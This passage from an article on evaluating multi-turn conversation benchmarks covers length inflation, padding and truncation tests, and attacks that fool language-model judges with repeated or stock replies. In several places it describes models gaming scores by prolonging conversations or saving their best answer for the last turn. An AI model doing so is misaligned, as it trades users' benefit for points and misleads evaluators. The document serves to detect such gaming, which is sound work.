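A sum or a plain average gives every turn equal weight, but people judging a conversation may not. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) summarizes psychological research that found both a primacy effect, in which early information has more influence on an overall judgment, and a recency effect, in which the latest information has more. The recency effect is stronger when people judge immediately.

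Most of the evidence on search and dialogue favors giving later turns more weight. *Investigating Cognitive Effects in Session-level Search User Satisfaction* (2019) reports a laboratory study in which satisfaction with a session correlated most with the last query. Chen and colleagues found that adding recency weights to sDCG raised its correlation with satisfaction from 0.03 to 0.35. Much of that gain may come from limiting how far the total can grow in a long session, because dividing sDCG by the number of queries, without recency weights, gave 0.31. In Siro and colleagues' dialogues, a successful suggestion in the final turn influenced the overall rating more than earlier turns did. These results conflict with Gong and colleagues' assumption that early turns matter most, although ratings collected right after a conversation may exaggerate the effect of its ending.

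Jiang and Allan also checked whether one good or bad moment could stand for a whole session.

| Query whose score represents the session | Correlation with self-rated performance |
|---|---|
| Last | 0.37 |
| Worst | 0.35 |
| Best | 0.27 |
| First | 0.26 |
| Mean of all queries | 0.35 |

The worst query correlated with people's judgments about as well as the mean did, which gives some support to the minimum rule in MT-Bench-101. There is little sign that the best moment dominates those judgments. But with only 80 sessions, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.1, so their order could easily change in a larger study.

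Even if endings strongly influence satisfaction, rewarding a system for them would be risky, because a system that earns most of its score on the last turn can benefit from saving its best answer until then. Chen and colleagues found a related conflict in search sessions, where a recency-weighted version of sDCG predicted satisfaction better than ordinary sDCG but was worse at identifying sessions that saved the user time. They compared pairs of sessions that the two versions ranked differently, and checked both rankings against how soon the user would have reached the last result they needed. Ordinary sDCG agreed with this check in 84% of the pairs and the recency-weighted version in 62%.

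### Choosing what to divide by

The choice of denominator should follow from what the designer wants to measure.

The designer can measure the benefit of a conversation by dividing the improvement in the user's state by the improvement that was realistically possible, as Zhu and colleagues do. The benefit shouldn't be divided by the number of turns. Under this measure, A and B tie because they delivered the same benefit, and a separate turn count shows that A was faster.

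If speed matters, success weighted by length is better than a per-turn average because it scores failures as zero. It needs a reference length long enough to do the job properly. A fixed penalty per turn also works if the designer can justify its size, ideally by fitting it to ratings from users doing the same task.

Dividing the score by a fixed number of turns is right when a benchmark tests endurance, because an early end then means failure. This method suits SPINE, but not a support conversation that ends because the user feels better.

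Total risk should be measured per conversation or per user, because a per-turn rate doesn't show how risk builds up over a long conversation.

A per-turn average still makes sense for measuring the quality of a typical reply if the tested model can't change how many replies it gives.

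## How to test a benchmark for length inflation

A benchmark's formulas show how a turn's points change the score, but not how many points the judge will give that turn. Only an experiment can show whether a judge still awards a point the fifth time a model offers the same reassurance, or whether a model can raise its score by keeping the user talking.

### Adding turns to finished dialogues

In a padding test, the tester takes finished dialogues, inserts turns that do little or nothing for the user, and has the same judge score them again. The tester also has the judge score the unchanged dialogues twice to measure how much its scores vary between runs. Any difference beyond that variation comes from the inserted turns.

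The table shows what happens to a ten-turn dialogue in which every turn scores 3 if the tester adds five turns.

| Inserted turns | Score of each | Total (was 30) | Average (was 3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 30 | 2.0 |
| Mildly positive | 1 | 35 | 2.3 |
| Repeats that the judge scores like the originals | 3 | 45 | 3.0 |

A composite of the total and the average would fall in the first row and rise in the last. In the middle row it could rise or fall, depending on how it weights the two.

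*MT-OSC* (2026), a paper on models that lose track in multi-turn conversations, describes three ways to pad a dialogue: repeating turns from the middle, adding turns that contain only filler such as "Um" or "Anyway", and adding turns that fit the topic but aren't needed for the task. A test of an empathy benchmark should also include replies that acknowledge, in new words, a feeling the user has already expressed, because these are the most likely to earn a point each.

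Inserting a turn can change more than a conversation's length. *MORTAR* (2024), which tests dialogue systems by duplicating, removing and shuffling rounds of a conversation, points out that such edits can affect whether the final question still has an answer.

*Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) guards against this. The Chinese benchmark has 209 tasks that test whether a model keeps track of details over 12 to 76 turns. In one task, the user mentions cat hair on the couch in turn 2, makes small talk for about forty turns, and then asks for ten flowers for the home, suggesting lilies, which are deadly to cats.

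Ye and colleagues fix the correct answer and the scoring items before inserting the irrelevant turns, from about 5 to more than 40 per task. They then audit these turns to make sure that none changes the answer or gives it away. In a task about livestreaming, for example, the answer depends on the user being in seventh grade, so they reject any turn that implies the user is an adult.

A padding test should follow this order of work, though Hy-MultiTurn doesn't test for padding. It scores only the final response, so extra turns can't earn points, and Ye and colleagues don't compare scores with and without the inserted turns.

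The tester should also rescore the original turns, because padding may change how the judge sees them. *AMEL* (2026) found that a one-sided message history shifts a language model's judgments, and that five turns of it shift them about as much as fifty. The change in a total therefore has two parts:

change in total = points for the inserted turns + change in points for the original turns.

If five inserted turns earn 1 point each but the judge marks each of the ten original turns down by 0.2, the total rises by 3 points. Five inserted turns may be enough to reveal the drop in the original turns' scores. The points from inserted turns can keep growing as more are added, so the tester should try several amounts of padding.

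In EMPA, inserted turns that earn points also change the simulated user's state. Later replies can then add more or less to the score even if the judge rates them as before, and the dialogue may meet the conditions for success sooner. The tester should score each padded dialogue both with and without the stopping rule.

### Attacking the judge with empty replies

*Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems* (Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe, 2025) tested whether automatic judges prefer bad replies to good ones. It used 100 casual conversations from the DailyDialog dataset and 60 from Topical-Chat, whose speakers were given facts to use in their replies. For each conversation, it generated about 20 bad replies using fixed rules.

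Two of the four kinds of attack resemble padding. Static replies are stock phrases such as "Hello" or "I don't know, what do you think?" Context repetition copies the previous speaker's message, alone or before a good reply, or repeats one of the given facts. An attack succeeds if the bad reply scores at least as high as the good one.

The table shows how often the attacks succeeded. UniEval is a small model trained to score dialogue, and the other judges are general language models prompted to score it. Agreement with people is the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between each judge's scores and overall human ratings on DailyDialog.

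| Judge | Agreement with people | Repetition, DailyDialog | Repetition, Topical-Chat | Static replies, DailyDialog | Static replies, Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniEval | 0.35 | 76% | 4% | 6% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | 0.42 | 40% | 20% | 10% | 14% |
| Mixtral | 0.51 | 43% | 9% | 6% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.51 | 48% | 40% | 4% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 6% | 2% | 2% | 1% |

An evaluator's agreement with human raters is a poor guide to its robustness. GPT-3.5 agreed with human raters almost as well as GPT-4o did, but repetition fooled it eight times as often on DailyDialog. The dataset matters too, since UniEval failed badly on DailyDialog but hardly at all on Topical-Chat. Vasselli and colleagues suspect that the longer replies in Topical-Chat make repetition easier to recognize.

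The low figures for static replies are less reassuring for a running total, because any score above zero raises the total. In this study, a bad reply succeeded only if it matched or beat a good one. The language-model judges used a scale from 1 to 5, so even "Hello" would add at least a point. Vasselli and colleagues also tested only single replies, so their results don't show how a judge would treat the tenth stock phrase in one conversation.

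### Telling the same model to talk for longer

A padding test does not account for the user, who might lose patience and leave. In a live test, the same model talks to the same simulated users under three conditions. It is told to keep the conversation going, told to finish as soon as the user has what they need, or given no instruction about length.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) tested AlpacaEval, which scores single answers, for length inflation. A judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model, a version of GPT-4. The paper prompted the baseline model itself to be detailed or concise, and the model's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. A statistical correction for length narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%.

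Length still affected scores after the correction. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) varied the limits given to a small model trained to obey them, which moved its corrected win rate from 23% to 29%. A designer who adds a safeguard such as EPM-Q's density index should therefore rerun the test with it in place.

Testing a conversation benchmark also requires measuring whether the user ended up better off. If the model told to prolong the conversation scores higher but its users end in the same state as before, length has inflated the score. If the users are also better off, the higher score may be deserved. The measure of benefit must not grow with length, so a capped measure of the user's final state would work, but EPM-Q's net score would not.

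Detecting a small effect takes many conversations. Suppose the difference between the two instructions varies across scenarios with a standard deviation of 10 points. With EMPA's 30 cases, the standard error of the average difference would be about 1.8 points, which is too large to detect a one-point gain. Reducing it to 0.5 points would take 400 pairs of conversations.

It also makes sense to repeat the test with a second judge and a second simulator. When Pombal and colleagues swapped theirs, the ranking of the models stayed similar but the distribution of scores changed, so the amount of inflation could change too.

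A negative result doesn't rule out length inflation, because a model given a one-line instruction to prolong conversations may be much worse at it than a model trained for thousands of steps on a score that rewards it.

### Scoring every dialogue at the same length

A truncation test cuts every existing dialogue off at the same turn and scores what is left, so it needs no new conversations. Dialogues that ended earlier keep their original scores. The table shows the test applied to the running totals of models A, B and D.

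| Scored up to turn | A | B | D | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 8 | D |
| 8 | 24 | 12 | 8 | A |
| 16 | 24 | 24 | 8 | A and B tie |
| 20 | 24 | 30 | 8 | B |

B takes the lead only after turn 16, eight turns after A's user left. If a model's rank depends on turns that users of the other models didn't need, the benchmark is rewarding length.

A single cutoff can mislead, as the first row shows. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had language models judge medical conversations with 2, 4, 6 or 8 turns visible. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked first at 2 turns and eighth at 8. Neither rank is wrong, but publishing only one would hide how much the result depends on the cutoff.

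Truncation also helps with a weakness of padding tests. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of bias in language-model judges, warns that expanding a text mixes the effect of its length with the effect of the filler's quality. If padded dialogues score lower, the cause may be poor filler rather than length. Cutting real dialogues short adds no filler, but it can remove turns that helped the user. It also scores a model on a conversation that the model had paced to end later.

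### Why a correlation isn't enough

The correlation between conversation length and score in existing data can overstate or understate length inflation, though it would be easier to check.

*SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025) collected 695 conversations between 109 employees of a large technology company and one of four AI agents. The employees decided when to stop, then rated every reply for empathy. Conversations with at least one poorly rated reply averaged 11.7 turns, compared with 9.5 for the rest.

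A conversation may run longer because the assistant misunderstood the user, who then had to explain again. One participant needed four rounds of feedback to get a detailed plan for a backpacking trip. But a longer conversation also has more chances to go wrong.

The published figures allow a rough check of the second explanation. Conversations averaged 10.0 turns, with a standard deviation of 6.2. If every turn carried the same small risk of a poor rating, conversations with a poor turn would average about 13 turns and the others about 9. Suh and colleagues found a smaller gap, so chance alone could explain it. Poor replies may still lengthen some conversations and lead users to abandon others.

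Conversations with a poor turn also received much lower overall empathy ratings. A simple correlation between length and ratings could therefore suggest that longer conversations are worse, even if adding turns did not make them worse.

Differences between models can also hide length inflation. On the EMPA leaderboard, the earlier reanalysis showed that models with longer dialogues did less total work, even though any turn with positive work raises its dialogue's total. Weak models take more turns and do less work, which hides the effect of an extra turn for any one model.

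A correlation with length can still be a warning sign. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced Arena-Hard, a benchmark of single answers, compared the benchmark's scores with those from a hypothetical judge that always picks the longer answer. The correlation was 0.40, and it dropped to 0.23 after a correction for style. A conversation benchmark could make the same comparison with a judge that always picks the longer conversation. A high correlation would be a good reason to run the experiments, but a low one wouldn't rule out length inflation.

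### What EMPA's own validation tested

Zhang and colleagues tested EMPA with pairs of dialogues that differed in one respect. Their main measure was effective work, the part of a reply's effect that moves the user in the needed direction.

The first test, called persona flip, used 251 replies that had all received positive scores, averaging 2.61 points. It kept the dialogue and the reply unchanged but altered the description of the user's needs, turning some high priorities into low ones and adding matching likes and dislikes, such as a dislike of abstract jargon. A judge that scored only the reply's wording would give the same score as before.

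The second test replaced 98 replies with the showy, empty alternatives described earlier. Zhang and colleagues also repeated both tests with two simpler scores. One keeps the judge's ratings but adds them up with fixed weights, ignoring direction. They label the other in their results table as a language model judging directly, without the rubric.

| Test | Score | Mean change | Median change | Pairs that fell | Ties |
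|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona flip | Effective work | −1.22 | −0.17 | 72.5% | 3.2% |
| Persona flip | Weighted ratings | −0.09 | 0.00 | 46.2% | 44.2% |
| Persona flip | Direct judge | −0.25 | 0.00 | 29.1% | 52.2% |
| Empty replies | Effective work | −4.36 | −4.68 | 81.6% | 3.1% |
| Empty replies | Weighted ratings | −0.36 | −0.42 | 85.9% | 5.1% |
| Empty replies | Direct judge | +1.65 | +1.33 | 25.5% | 4.1% |

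The persona flip shows that the score depends on who the user is. The 95% confidence interval for the mean change runs from −1.47 to −0.97, and grouping the pairs by case gives a similar mean of −1.17. But the median change is tiny, so most of the effect comes from a minority of pairs with large drops. About a quarter of the scores went up.

The evidence from the empty replies is stronger, with a confidence interval from −5.15 to −3.57. The comparisons with simpler scores are harder to interpret. Weighted ratings detected the empty replies slightly more often than effective work did, but they fell by much less. Zhang and colleagues take the smaller drop as lower sensitivity, although they don't show that the two scores share a scale.

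The paper also describes the "direct judge" figures in two ways. According to the text, they reflect the size of a reply's effect, regardless of direction. If that is right, the rise of 1.65 doesn't show that empty replies passed as good ones under this score, because harsher penalties would also raise it. A reply penalized 2 points on all three axes has an effect of size 3.46, twice that of a reply that earns 1 point on each.

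None of these tests changes the number of turns, and the paper reports no padding test. They measure what a reply does, so they don't examine EPM-Q as a whole or the net score, which is the part that length can most easily inflate. The paper's case against length gaming rests on its argument about density.

The same paired design would work for a padding test. EMPA's rubric doesn't reward repetition, so copied turns probably wouldn't raise the score. The best padding to try is varied, mildly helpful reassurance.

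People would have to confirm that the inserted turns are padding, and a pilot study by Zhang and colleagues suggests keeping their task simple. Annotators in the pilot rated replies as if they were the simulated user and disagreed substantially, partly because they couldn't imagine being an elite climber or someone with a rare disease. Annotators should agree more easily on whether a turn tells the user anything new.

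### What a benchmark should publish

Outsiders can do some of this checking if a benchmark publishes the right figures. The most useful is each model's number of turns per dialogue, with the spread as well as the mean, because a few dialogues that run to the limit can account for much of an average. Arena-Hard already lists average answer length beside each model's win rate. Readers can see, for example, that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were practically tied at 79.3% and 79.2%, although GPT-4o's answers were 23% longer.

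A benchmark should also report why conversations ended, since a twenty-turn conversation may have ended in success or because the user gave up. EMPA's software records the reason for each ending, but the paper's chart of outcomes leaves out timeouts, the category that matters most for length.

A benchmark should report totals and per-turn averages together, calculated from the same dialogues and before any weighting. Readers can then see when a model leads on one and trails on the other, and can check the arithmetic. *Echo-N1* gives turn counts for individual cases, and these show that the published divisor for density doesn't fit the published scores. If a benchmark also releases the score of every turn, anyone can repeat the truncation test at any length.
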